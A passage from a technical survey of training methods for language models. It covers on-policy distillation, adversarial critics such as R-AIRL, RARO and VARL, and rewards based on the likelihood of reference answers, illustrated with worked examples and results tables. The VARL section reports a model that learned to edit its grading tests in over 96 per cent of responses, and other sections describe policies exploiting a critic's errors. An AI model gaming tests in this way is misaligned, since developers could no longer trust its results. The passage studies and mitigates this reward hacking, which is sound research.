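$$\pi_\theta(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)} + \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T\big]\right].$$

The factor in front is the student's own probability. If there are two possible tokens and the student gives one a probability of 0.001 where the teacher gives it 0.5, the push on that token is about 0.007. With forward KL, the push would be $\pi_T(v) - \pi_\theta(v)$, or 0.499. A student can therefore take a very long time to learn a method it almost never tries, which is one reason to run SFT first.

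*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case where self-distillation was competitive with GRPO when the model gave a single answer, but less likely to produce at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. Showing the teacher several correct demonstrations did not fully fix this. In other comparisons in the survey, self-distillation did better for some numbers of attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation improved on SFT for every number of attempts up to 128, perhaps because they trained with forward KL.

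## Training a reward model to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities, which a human expert cannot supply and a commercial model may not return. A developer who has demonstrations can instead train a classifier to distinguish them from the policy's responses, and use the classifier's score as a reward. Researchers call this classifier a discriminator or a critic, but it is different from the critic in PPO, which predicts future rewards.

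The basic loop has four steps:

1. Sample responses from the policy for prompts that have demonstrations.
2. Train the critic to score the demonstrations high and the policy's responses low.
3. Update the policy with RL, giving more reward to responses that the critic takes for demonstrations.
4. Go back to step 1, because a critic trained on old responses may misjudge new ones.

Let $D(y)$ be the critic's probability that response $y$ is a demonstration. A perfect critic that sees equal numbers of both kinds gives

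$$D(y) = \frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_E(y\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}, \qquad \log\frac{D(y)}{1-D(y)} = \log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}.$$

If the expert writes a certain response 30 per cent of the time and the policy writes it 10 per cent of the time, then $D = 0.75$ and the log-odds are $\log 3$, or 1.10. The log-odds equal the total reward that on-policy distillation gives a whole response, so maximising them also reduces the reverse KL divergence from the policy to the expert. Unlike distillation, this method estimates the ratio of the two probabilities with a trained network, and the policy can exploit the network's errors.

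### Learning the reward and the policy together

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, derive a similar loop from the SFT objective. They look for the reward whose optimal policy makes the demonstrations most likely:

$$\max_r\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\big[\log\pi_r(y\mid x)\big], \qquad \pi_r = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}].$$

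This is a two-level problem, because every candidate reward requires its own RL problem. The exact solution for a KL-penalised policy simplifies it. The log-likelihood becomes $\log\pi_{\text{ref}} + r/\beta - \log Z$, and $\log Z$ equals the highest value of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]/\beta - \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]$ that any policy can reach. Leaving out $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which does not depend on the reward, we get

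$$\max_r\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)}{\beta}\right] + \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}],$$

where $y$ is a demonstration and $\tilde y$ is a sample from the policy. Each reward update raises the score of a demonstration and lowers the score of a sample. If half the policy's answers to the pay problem are 460 and half are 510, the score of 460 rises on balance and the score of 510 falls. Once the policy always answers 460, the changes cancel.

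The method assumes that the expert is close to optimal for some reward with a KL penalty. As with maximum-entropy IRL, the result differs from SFT only if something limits the reward. Li, Li and colleagues give an example with three responses that are equally likely under the reference model, only one of which appears in the data. SFT gives that response a probability of 1. With rewards between 0 and $R$, the two-level method gives it $e^{R/\beta}/(2+e^{R/\beta})$, which is 79 per cent at $R/\beta = 2$, leaving about 11 per cent for each of the other two.

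They also trained models on only the preferred responses from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences between pairs of responses. On test pairs, SFT gave the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, whereas the two-level method favoured the preferred response. Their approach raised a model's score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of public benchmarks, from 59.47 to 61.03 per cent, which is a modest gain given the extra sampling and second network it requires.

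### Dropping the reward model

Li, Li and colleagues also propose a version without a separate reward model, and note that it closely resembles self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen and colleagues published in 2024. SPIN uses the log-ratio between the model being trained and its own previous version as the reward. In round $k$, it samples a response $\tilde y$ from the previous model $\pi_k$, pairs it with the demonstration $y$, and minimises

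$$-\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)}{\pi_k(\tilde y\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $\lambda$ sets the scale. The new model then becomes $\pi_{k+1}$ and writes the next round's samples.

SPIN needs no critic and no RL, but it treats every demonstration as better than every sample. Suppose the model solves the pay problem correctly but writes the overtime rate as "(1.2 × 10)" instead of "12". SPIN lowers the probability of this solution just as it would for one that ends in the wrong answer, 510. These errors would cancel over many demonstrations if the model already matched the expert, but most datasets have only one demonstration per prompt. SPIN's reward is also implicit, and Razin and colleagues found that this kind of reward is sensitive to wording.

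In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) tested almost the same recipe as a baseline, which they called iterative DPO. They started from an SFT model and ran three rounds, sampling one response per question in each. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, accuracy was 40.7 per cent after SFT and 40.4, 32.5 and 32.2 per cent after the three rounds. On DeepMath, a large set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 42.3 per cent after SFT to 36.9, 36.5 and 32.8 per cent. Results on poetry were erratic, with the largest gain at 3 billion parameters and a collapse at 1.5 billion. The method penalises correct answers that differ from the demonstrations, which probably explains some of the decline on mathematics.

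### Critics that recognise style

A separate critic can make the same mistake. If all demonstrations are positive examples and all the policy's responses are negative ones, the critic may learn to separate them by phrasing, because that is easiest. For example, if the expert opens the last line with "Total earnings", the critic can recognize demonstrations by that phrase, which has nothing to do with overtime pay. The policy then earns reward by copying the phrase.

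Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, change the labels to remove such clues. Their method, Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (R-AIRL), uses these training examples for the critic:

| | Source | Pay problem |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Demonstrations | The expert's solution |
| Positive | Policy responses with the same final answer as the demonstration | Any solution that ends in 460 |
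| Negative | Policy responses with a different final answer | A solution that ends in 510 |
| Negative | Demonstrations with an inserted error | The expert's solution with "5 × 12" changed to "5 × 13" |

Both sides of the comparison now include writing from the policy and the expert. For GSM8K, a program creates the corruptions by flipping arithmetic signs, changing numbers slightly, or swapping the final answer with an earlier number. For the other datasets, a version of ChatGPT writes plausible reasoning that leads to each wrong option, which requires a strong model and a list of wrong answers.

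An ablation with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K measured how much each change helped. The middle column gives the chance that a correct response scores higher than an incorrect one.

| Critic's training data | Correct scores higher (%) | Policy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All policy responses negative | 62 | 31 |
| Labels from answer agreement | 77 | 56 |
| With changed numbers | 78 | 58 |
| With swapped numbers | 84 | 56 |
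| With changed signs | 85 | 56 |

Answer agreement accounts for almost all of the policy's improvement. The corruptions made the critic better at ranking responses but did not clearly improve the policy. They also made the critic's rewards depend less on format. In the fully corrupted setting, the correlation between reward and format cues fell from 0.28 to 0.11, while the correlation with correctness rose to 0.54.

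### Scores for every token

The R-AIRL critic is a language model whose output layer gives one number per token instead of next-token probabilities. Let $D_t$ be its probability that the response belongs to the positive class, given the text up to token $t$. The critic minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{positive}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t m_t\log D_t\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{negative}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t m_t\log(1-D_t)\right].$$

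The mask $m_t$ is 1 at the positions the critic scores and 0 elsewhere. Fanconi and colleagues compare three densities: sparse, which scores only the last token; interval, which scores every 15th token; and dense, which scores every token. The reward at a scored position is the log-odds $\log D_t - \log(1-D_t)$, and each unscored token gets the score of the next scored token.

Every token in a response has the same label, so the critic learns to predict from an unfinished solution whether the whole response will be positive. This is close to the value $V(s)$ from the first section. If the critic reproduced the invented values for the pay problem, both solutions would score +0.41 after the first step, and after the second the correct solution would score +2.94 and the faulty one −2.94. The addition that produces 510 would also score very low, although it contains no new mistake, because the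 response will still end in a wrong answer. Assigning credit to a step would therefore require using the change in score rather than the score itself.

The policy update averages the token scores within each response, standardises these averages within a group as GRPO does, and gives every token in a response the same resulting advantage. The correct first step of a faulty solution therefore gets the same penalty as the mistake, as it would with an outcome reward. The experiments test whether a critic that scores more positions ranks whole responses better, but they do not test token-level credit assignment.

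Averaging token scores can also hide errors late in a response. A 100-token response that scores +1 on each of its first 90 tokens and −3 on each of its last 10 averages +0.6, while a sparse critic gives it −3.

### Results with sparse, interval and dense scores

To keep training stable, Fanconi and colleagues first train the critic alone for 250 steps. They then update it three times for each policy update, clip extreme rewards, and mix in examples from the 50 most recent batches. The table gives accuracy with one answer per question. MMLU-Pro has ten-option questions from many subjects, and MedReason has questions from medical exams. The last column shows results for RL with a verifier that checks the final answer.

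| Dataset and model | SFT | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
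| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 66.5 | 69.2 |
| MedReason, Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 75.1 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 71.8 |

Sparse scores were the best of the three densities in seven of nine settings and beat SFT in seven of nine. Only the gains on GSM8K, about 14 to 16 points, clearly exceed the margins of error, which are around two points either way. Some of that gap may exist because copying GSM8K's human-written solutions during SFT made the models worse, but the table doesn't include their accuracy before training, which would be needed to check.

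The most striking case is Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, which reached 85.8 per cent when trained with sparse scores and 38.4 per cent with dense ones. Fanconi and colleagues think dense training amplifies the critic's mistakes on individual tokens, which makes the policy's reward noisier. The averaging may make this worse by giving a confident opening more weight than the final answer. But dense scores worked about as well as sparse ones on Qwen3-4B, so the failure also depends on the model.

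### Is answer agreement a verifier?

On these three datasets, I think checking for answer agreement amounts to using a verifier, because a verifier for GSM8K also compares a final answer with a reference answer. If the demonstrations are correct, answer agreement gives every response the same label as the verifier would. The pseudocode for R-AIRL describes the training sets as constructed "based on answer correctness". Fanconi and colleagues also chose checkpoints by their accuracy on validation questions.

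R-AIRL trains a critic on the label and rewards the policy with the critic's score, whereas RL with a verifier uses the label itself as the reward. RL with a verifier scored higher in all nine settings, though some of the differences are small. An outcome reward is therefore the better first choice when demonstrations end in short answers that a program can compare. Essays and poems have no such answers, so this way of choosing positives and negatives doesn't apply to them.

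### Using the critic after training

A trained critic can also score responses to new questions with no known answer, which a verifier that relies on reference answers cannot do. Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 responses per question and kept the one with the highest average score, giving later tokens more weight. This beat a random choice from the same samples in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain was 17.4 points, which raised the failed dense run on GSM8K to 55.7 per cent, still well below SFT. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, reranking raised the interval model from 53.5 to 62.2 per cent.

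Taking the most common answer is an alternative that takes less compute and needs no critic. The comparison below uses the sparse critic and samples from the SFT version of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. The figures are percentage-point gains over one random sample.

| Samples per question | Most common answer | Highest critic score | Vote weighted by critic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
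| 3 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 10.9 | 9.9 | 12.3 |
| 16 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 16.4 |

The critic helps most when there are too few samples for a useful vote. With 16 samples, adding its scores to the vote gains less than a point. In all 18 combinations tested, critics trained with other models or on other datasets also improved the choice among this SFT model's samples.

The last test measured whether the token scores can locate an error. Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in correct GSM8K solutions and left the final answer unchanged. They then checked whether the largest drop in score from one token to the next was near the error, as credit assignment would require. An interval critic, which scores blocks of 15 tokens, had the best result, placing 86.1 per cent of errors within seven tokens, but chance would give 56 per cent. The dense critic for Llama-3.1-8B provides stronger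 evidence, because it placed 65.8 per cent of errors within one token, where chance would give about 12 per cent.

The corruptions in the critic's training data included both kinds of error, so the test shows that the critic can find mistakes like those it trained on. Fanconi and colleagues print only a few examples for mistakes that models make by themselves.

### Comparing two answers

Cai and colleagues start from question–answer pairs that contain no reasoning. SFT on these pairs teaches a model to answer immediately. If a model reasons first, its probability of giving answer $a$ to question $q$ is $\sum_z \pi(a,z\mid q)$, a sum over every possible passage of reasoning $z$ that is infeasible to compute. Their method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), avoids computing this sum by using a critic that reads only the final answers.

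The critic is a language model that also reasons before it decides. In the simplest version it reads one answer and labels it "expert" or "policy". This works less well as the policy improves, because the critic ends up guessing and the policy's reward becomes a coin toss. RARO instead shows it the expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question and asks which is better, with a tie as a third option. The rewards are:

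| Critic's choice | Reward for the critic | Reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

These tie rewards apply to the mathematical tasks. A critic that can only guess gets 0.5 on average, so it does better by declaring a tie. Choosing an answer gives a higher expected reward once the critic's chance of being right exceeds 55 per cent. When two answers are equally good, a tie gives the policy a steady 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1. With GRPO, a group of ties then produces no update rather than a noisy one.

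On DeepMath the answers are short, and a tie is the critic's obvious choice when they match, so some of the reward comes from answer agreement, as in R-AIRL. When the answers differ, the critic has to work out which is right, because its prompt does not identify the expert's answer. The reward can also be exploited, because a wrong answer earns 1 whenever the critic prefers it. Any kind of wrong answer that the critic prefers more than 60 per cent of the time therefore earns more on average than matching the expert.

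One language model is both the policy and the critic. Each GRPO step trains it on a batch that mixes its answers with its judgements. Half of the critic's pairs come from a replay buffer of the policy's past answers, so that the critic doesn't forget how to reject earlier tricks.

### RARO on puzzles, mathematics and poetry

The Countdown demonstrations came from GPT-5, and the poetry demonstrations were about 40,000 published poems. The table shows accuracy in per cent, except for poetry, where it shows how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the original.

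| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0 | 29.6 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 35.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Best other method without a verifier | 40.4 | 37.7 | 49.3 | 5.1 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| RL with a verifier | 57.7 | 50.9 | 66.2 | – |

RARO comes close to the verifier on Countdown, where checking an answer takes a little arithmetic. On DeepMath, the critic may have to solve the problem to check an answer, and the gap is about 9 points for both models in the table. Cai and colleagues discarded the worked solutions that come with DeepMath, so the SFT baseline trained only on final answers. SFT on full solutions might have done better.

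The Countdown policy learned to search without any examples of searching. In one response it tries 19 combinations before it finds 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). Several of the attempts are repeats, and it labels 36 "too low" when the target is 24. The reward does not discourage this, because the critic receives only the final expression. Accuracy rose with the token limit, from 33.1 per cent at 256 tokens to 61.3 per cent at 4,096, while SFT stayed at 40.7 per cent.

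The poetry result depends on one language model's judgments. In the comparison that Cai and colleagues print, the critic gives reasons that are hard to follow, such as praising one poem for a "static and inventive feeling". They admit that the critic's preferences can change greatly during training and that they cannot extract a stable set of criteria from it.

After training, the critic can also choose among answers in a knockout tournament. With 16 answers, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on DeepMath from 57.8 to 68.4 per cent. The tournament takes 15 comparisons, and the critic judges each pair four times, so every question requires 60 judgements.

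Removing any part of the method lowered accuracy on DeepMath with the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3 | Steady improvement |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4 | – |
| No tie option | 38.6 | – |
| Critic reads one answer at a time | 36.9 | The policy's reward varied widely |
| Critic does not reason | 35.9 | The critic always chose a tie |
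| No replay buffer | 35.4 | Rewards swung up and down, then the critic always chose a tie |

The standard errors are about 1.9 points, so the benefit of shared weights is uncertain. Without the replay buffer or the critic's reasoning, RARO did no better than SFT. A failing critic settles on ties because always choosing a tie earns a reward of 0.55, more than it would get by being right only half the time.

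A RARO training step took 15 per cent longer than a step of RL with a verifier on Countdown and 32 per cent longer on DeepMath. Training takes longer mainly because RARO needs more steps, since the critic must become competent before its rewards are useful.

### Adding the critic to a verifier

A verifier covers correctness and ignores everything else about a response. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use a critic to supply the rest. In their method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), the reward is

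$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[\,y\text{ passes the verifier}\,]\cdot D(\phi(y),x),$$

where $\phi$ extracts the features that the critic may see. A response that fails the verifier gets zero however human it looks. The critic therefore needs only passing responses as negative examples, and style becomes the thing it should learn.

Multiplying the verifier's reward by the critic's works only if the critic's reward is positive. If the critic's reward were $\log D$ instead of $D$, a correct answer with $D = 0.5$ would get −0.69 and a wrong one would get 0, so training would favor the wrong answer. Adding the two rewards would still give 1 to a response that cheats the verifier and gets 0 from the critic, whereas multiplying them gives 0.

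On a bug-fixing task with human-written repairs, VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent and kept the edits small. RL with the verifier alone reached similar accuracy but learned to rewrite programs from scratch. Training with the critic alone kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy. Damani and colleagues infer that demonstrations show the style of an edit directly but convey correctness only implicitly. However, RARO's critic improved accuracy without a verifier, perhaps because it reasons about each answer before judging it.

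For story writing, the "verifier" was a language-model judge that compared each story with a human one. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 per cent. Stories from RL with this judge alone won slightly more often, but over half of them had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of the human ones.

The choice of $\phi$ mattered. A critic that read the full stories relied heavily on their length, and the policy's stories alternated between longer and shorter during training. VARL worked better when another model first summarised each story's plot, style and tone, and the critic read only the summary. For bug fixing, it was enough to remove the model's reasoning before the critic read the code. A developer can check for this kind of shortcut by measuring how well length alone separates demonstrations from samples.

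A third task let the model edit the tests used to grade its answers. With RL using the verifier alone, the model learned to cheat this way in over 96 per cent of responses, and KL penalties of two strengths did not prevent it. With VARL, the rate was 1 per cent, and true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent. Cheating increased briefly around step 30, then fell. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the critic learned to recognise it as a sign that the model had written the answer. The critic worked even though about 10 per cent of the demonstrations also cheated, but it would presumably have rewarded cheating if most of them had.

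The same kind of critic can replace a teacher's probabilities when they are unavailable. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) introduced generative adversarial distillation (GAD), in which a critic learns to distinguish the student's responses from those of a proprietary teacher that returns only text. In later papers, Damani and colleagues class GAD with methods that use no verifier, while Fanconi and colleagues group it with methods that add a verifier's reward to the critic's.

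### Reading the training curves

The critic changes during training, so a rising reward may come from better answers, a worse critic, or a trick the critic has not yet learned to detect. In ordinary RL, the standard is fixed, so a rising reward at least means that the policy is doing better by that standard.

The critic's accuracy is just as ambiguous, because it would be 50 per cent if the model copied the expert perfectly, but also if the critic could not tell good answers from bad ones. Fanconi and colleagues therefore treat a fall towards 50 per cent as a good sign only if accuracy on held-out questions rises at the same time. In their runs, rewards sometimes rose while held-out accuracy did not, and this happened more often with dense scores.

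| Critic's accuracy | Accuracy on held-out questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls towards 50% | Rises | The policy is approaching the expert |
| Falls towards 50% | Flat or falling | The critic is too weak, or the policy is exploiting it |
| Stays near 100% | Flat | The critic may be using a style shortcut |
| Swings up and down | Swings up and down | The policy is cycling through tricks that the critic forgets |

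R-AIRL also trains its critic on corrupted demonstrations, and a good critic should still recognise the inserted errors when the policy matches the expert. Accuracy of 50 per cent over all the training examples would therefore be a bad sign. Measuring accuracy separately on demonstrations, policy responses and corruptions is more informative.

For RARO, the share of ties replaces 50 per cent accuracy. In the successful DeepMath run, the share of ties settled at about 70 per cent. If every comparison ends in a tie, the critic earns 0.55 and the policy 0.6, whether the two answers are equally good or the critic has stopped judging. One way to tell these cases apart is to test the critic on pairs with one plainly wrong answer and see whether it still chooses a tie.

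When Cai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on poetry, the rewards fluctuated throughout training. The validation score also fluctuated, though it rose overall. The last checkpoint of such a run may be far from the best, and poetry has no held-out accuracy by which to choose a better one. A developer should therefore save many checkpoints and have them compared by people or by a judge not used in training.

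## Scoring answers and reasoning against a demonstrated answer

RARO's critic learns to compare the policy's answer with the demonstrated one. A developer can also compute a reward from the demonstrated answer without training a critic. The reward can be the probability that the model gives this answer after its own reasoning, the similarity between the model's steps and the expert's, or a judge's score using a checklist based on the answer.

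### How likely is the answer after this reasoning?

Suppose a dataset contains the pay question and the answer 460, but no working. Call the question $x$, the demonstrated or "reference" answer $a^*$, and the model's reasoning $z$. The probability that the model reaches the reference answer is

$$\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\big].$$

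This is the marginal likelihood of the answer, the sum that RARO avoids computing. The average over a few samples is an unbiased estimate of it.

For example, the policy might reason soundly half the time and get $60 for the overtime, and the other half multiply by 22 and get $110. It then answers 460 with probability 0.9 after the sound reasoning and 0.02 after the faulty reasoning. The marginal likelihood of 460 is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.46.

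Training needs questions with reference answers and proceeds as follows:

1. Sample several passages of reasoning for each question, stopping before the final answer.
2. Append the reference answer to each passage and run the model over the text once to get the probability of each answer token.
3. Combine these probabilities into a reward for the reasoning.
4. Update the policy to make high-reward reasoning more likely, and also train it to write the reference answer after the reasoning.

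Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use the probability $\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)$ itself as the reward and call the method VeriFree. If only one string counts as correct, the expected reward is the same as with an exact-match verifier. The verifier's reward is noisier because it depends on which answer the model samples. In the example, the verifier gives sound reasoning 0 one time in ten because of a slip in the last line, whereas VeriFree always gives it 0.9. Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's single-sample gradient estimate never has more variance than the verifier's.

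### Taking the logarithm

SFT maximises the logarithm of the answer's probability, and one can do the same here. The logarithm of an average is hard to estimate without bias from samples, so Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, maximise a lower bound instead:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_z\big[\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\big].$$

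This is Jensen's inequality, which holds because the logarithm curves downwards. In the example, the left side is log 0.46 = −0.78 and the right side is the average of log 0.9 and log 0.02, which is −2.01. The two sides are equal only if every passage of reasoning makes the answer equally likely.

Averaging the probabilities of $n$ samples before taking the logarithm gives a tighter bound. With two samples it is −1.39 in the example, and it approaches −0.78 as $n$ grows. Tang and colleagues call the resulting method JEPO. Each sample's advantage is the logarithm of the group's average minus the same quantity without that sample. If a group contains one sound and one faulty passage, and each method uses the other sample as the baseline, the advantages are:

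| Reward | Sound reasoning | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | +0.88 | −0.88 |
| Log-probability | +3.81 | −3.81 |
| Two-sample bound | +3.14 | −0.67 |

The two-sample bound penalises a failure less when the other sample succeeds, so the policy has more freedom to try different approaches. In practice, Tang and colleagues rescale and clip the advantages.

The two kinds of reward also differ in how they train the answer itself. The gradient of the expected probability is

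$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x) + \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\big)\Big].$$

The last term is an SFT step on the reference answer, with a weight of 0.9 after the sound reasoning and 0.02 after the faulty reasoning. With the log-probability reward, this weight is always 1, so the model also learns to write 460 after calculating 400 + 110. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this encourages answers that don't follow from the reasoning. Tang and colleagues' method allows the weight to be reduced. They found that weights from 0 to 0.01 tended to work for short answers, but longer answers needed a weight of about 1.

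### Results with short answers

Zhou and colleagues compared VeriFree with a method that used a 1.5-billion-parameter model as a verifier. They trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with answers of fewer than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 59.8 to 67.2 per cent with VeriFree and to 65.9 per cent with the verifier. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 33.3 to 46.9 per cent with VeriFree and to 47.0 per cent with the verifier. VeriFree therefore matched the verifier without running a second model.

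Cutting the response at the visible start of the answer can split the text into different tokens from those the model wrote. Zhou and colleagues moved the cut by one character to match the token boundaries, because training was unstable otherwise.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) scores an answer by the average probability of its tokens, so that longer answers can be used too. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so one unlikely synonym can make it very small. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but only moves the average from 0.54 to 0.55.

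They also subtract the score that the reference answer gets with no reasoning, then clip the result to between 0 and 1. Without this correction, accuracy fell by 2.7 points on TheoremQA, a set of science and maths problems, and by 2.4 points on Minerva. GRPO already cancels this constant when it subtracts the group mean, so the benefit probably comes from the clipping, which gives zero reward to any reasoning that doesn't raise the reference answer's score.

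| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | TheoremQA | Minerva | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 37.6 | 40.9 |
| VeriFree | 47.6 | 49.0 | 49.4 |
| Model as verifier (General Reasoner) | 52.1 | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| Rule-based verifier | 52.2 | 54.9 | 52.6 |
| RLPR | 55.4 | 56.5 | 53.6 |
| RLPR with whole-answer likelihood | 33.5 | 34.2 | – |

The last row is worse than no training. VeriFree also uses whole-answer probability but excludes long answers, which probably explains why it avoids this collapse. RLPR's average lead over the rule-based verifier is small, and the verifier was at a disadvantage because the training questions came from outside mathematics. On 50 such questions with human-marked responses, the verifier scored 0.61 at ranking correct responses above incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.95 on maths. Adding RLPR's reward to a rule-based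 one on maths data raised the TheoremQA score from 44.8 to 48.8 but lowered the Minerva score from 50.0 to 49.0.

A reference answer is usually one of several acceptable strings. If the model reasons soundly and then writes "460" half the time and "$460.00" the other half, its reward is 0.5 even though it is always right. Zhou and colleagues found that adding equivalent answers to the training data improved results slightly. Tang and colleagues conclude that ordinary RL has the advantage when a verifier can recognise equivalent answers.

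### Probability or log-probability?

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards under the same conditions, using two instruction-tuned models of 3 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy first when the model always picks its most likely token, then when it samples at temperature 1. DeepScaleR is another set of maths problems with short answers.

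| Setting | Verifier | Probability | Average token probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 / 41.4 | 44.2 / 41.4 | 44.0 / 38.4 | 43.3 / 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 / 55.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 57.4 / 47.3 | 56.8 / 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 / 28.5 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 30.8 / 21.7 | 32.4 / 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 / 38.6 | 38.7 / 36.8 | 39.2 / 28.8 | 37.9 / 25.8 |

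When the model decoded by picking the most likely tokens, all four rewards performed about equally well, and the differences were mostly small given that each score is an average over two runs. SFT on the answers alone reached only 10 to 18 per cent, so the reasoning was essential.

Sampling lowers the accuracy of the models trained on log-probability. Suppose the model's reasoning leaves a 60 per cent chance that 460 is right and a 40 per cent chance that 510 is. Always answering 460 maximises the expected probability of the right answer, and is right 60 per cent of the time. Maximising the expected log-probability instead means assigning a probability of 0.6 to 460 and 0.4 to 510. Sampling from those probabilities gives the right answer 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time, while picking the more likely answer is still right 60 per cent of the time. The probabilities usefully reflect the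 model's uncertainty, but a developer who deploys the model should sample at a low temperature.

### Long answers make the reasoning disappear

A long reference answer has a tiny probability even when the model predicts it well. If the model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Raising each token's probability to 0.81 increases the answer's log-probability by 2.5, a clear signal, but leaves its probability at practically zero.

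Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested this on written proofs and on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with longer answers. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model finds the reference answer less surprising. These are the results for Llama:

| Training | Proofs: perplexity | Proofs: reasoning tokens | Alpaca: perplexity | Alpaca: reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 | 3.85 | 134 |
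| Probability | 3.62 | 470 | 4.84 | 59 |
| Average token probability | 3.05 | 9 | 2.59 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 | 2.56 | 14 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 | 2.57 | 15 |
| SFT without reasoning | 3.04 | 5 | 2.56 | 5 |

The model learned nothing about the proofs from the probability reward. With the log-probability reward, it matched SFT but almost stopped reasoning, so the training had largely become a more complicated form of SFT. The five tokens in the SFT row are only formatting.

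At the start of training, answers tended to have a lower log-probability after longer reasoning, so RL favoured shorter reasoning. Reasoning length later recovered on the maths problems with short answers, but not where answers were long. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty and a penalty for short reasoning. Both preserved the reasoning but gave worse results. Teaching the model before RL to write answers after reasoning also kept the length stable, but the final result was no better than SFT.

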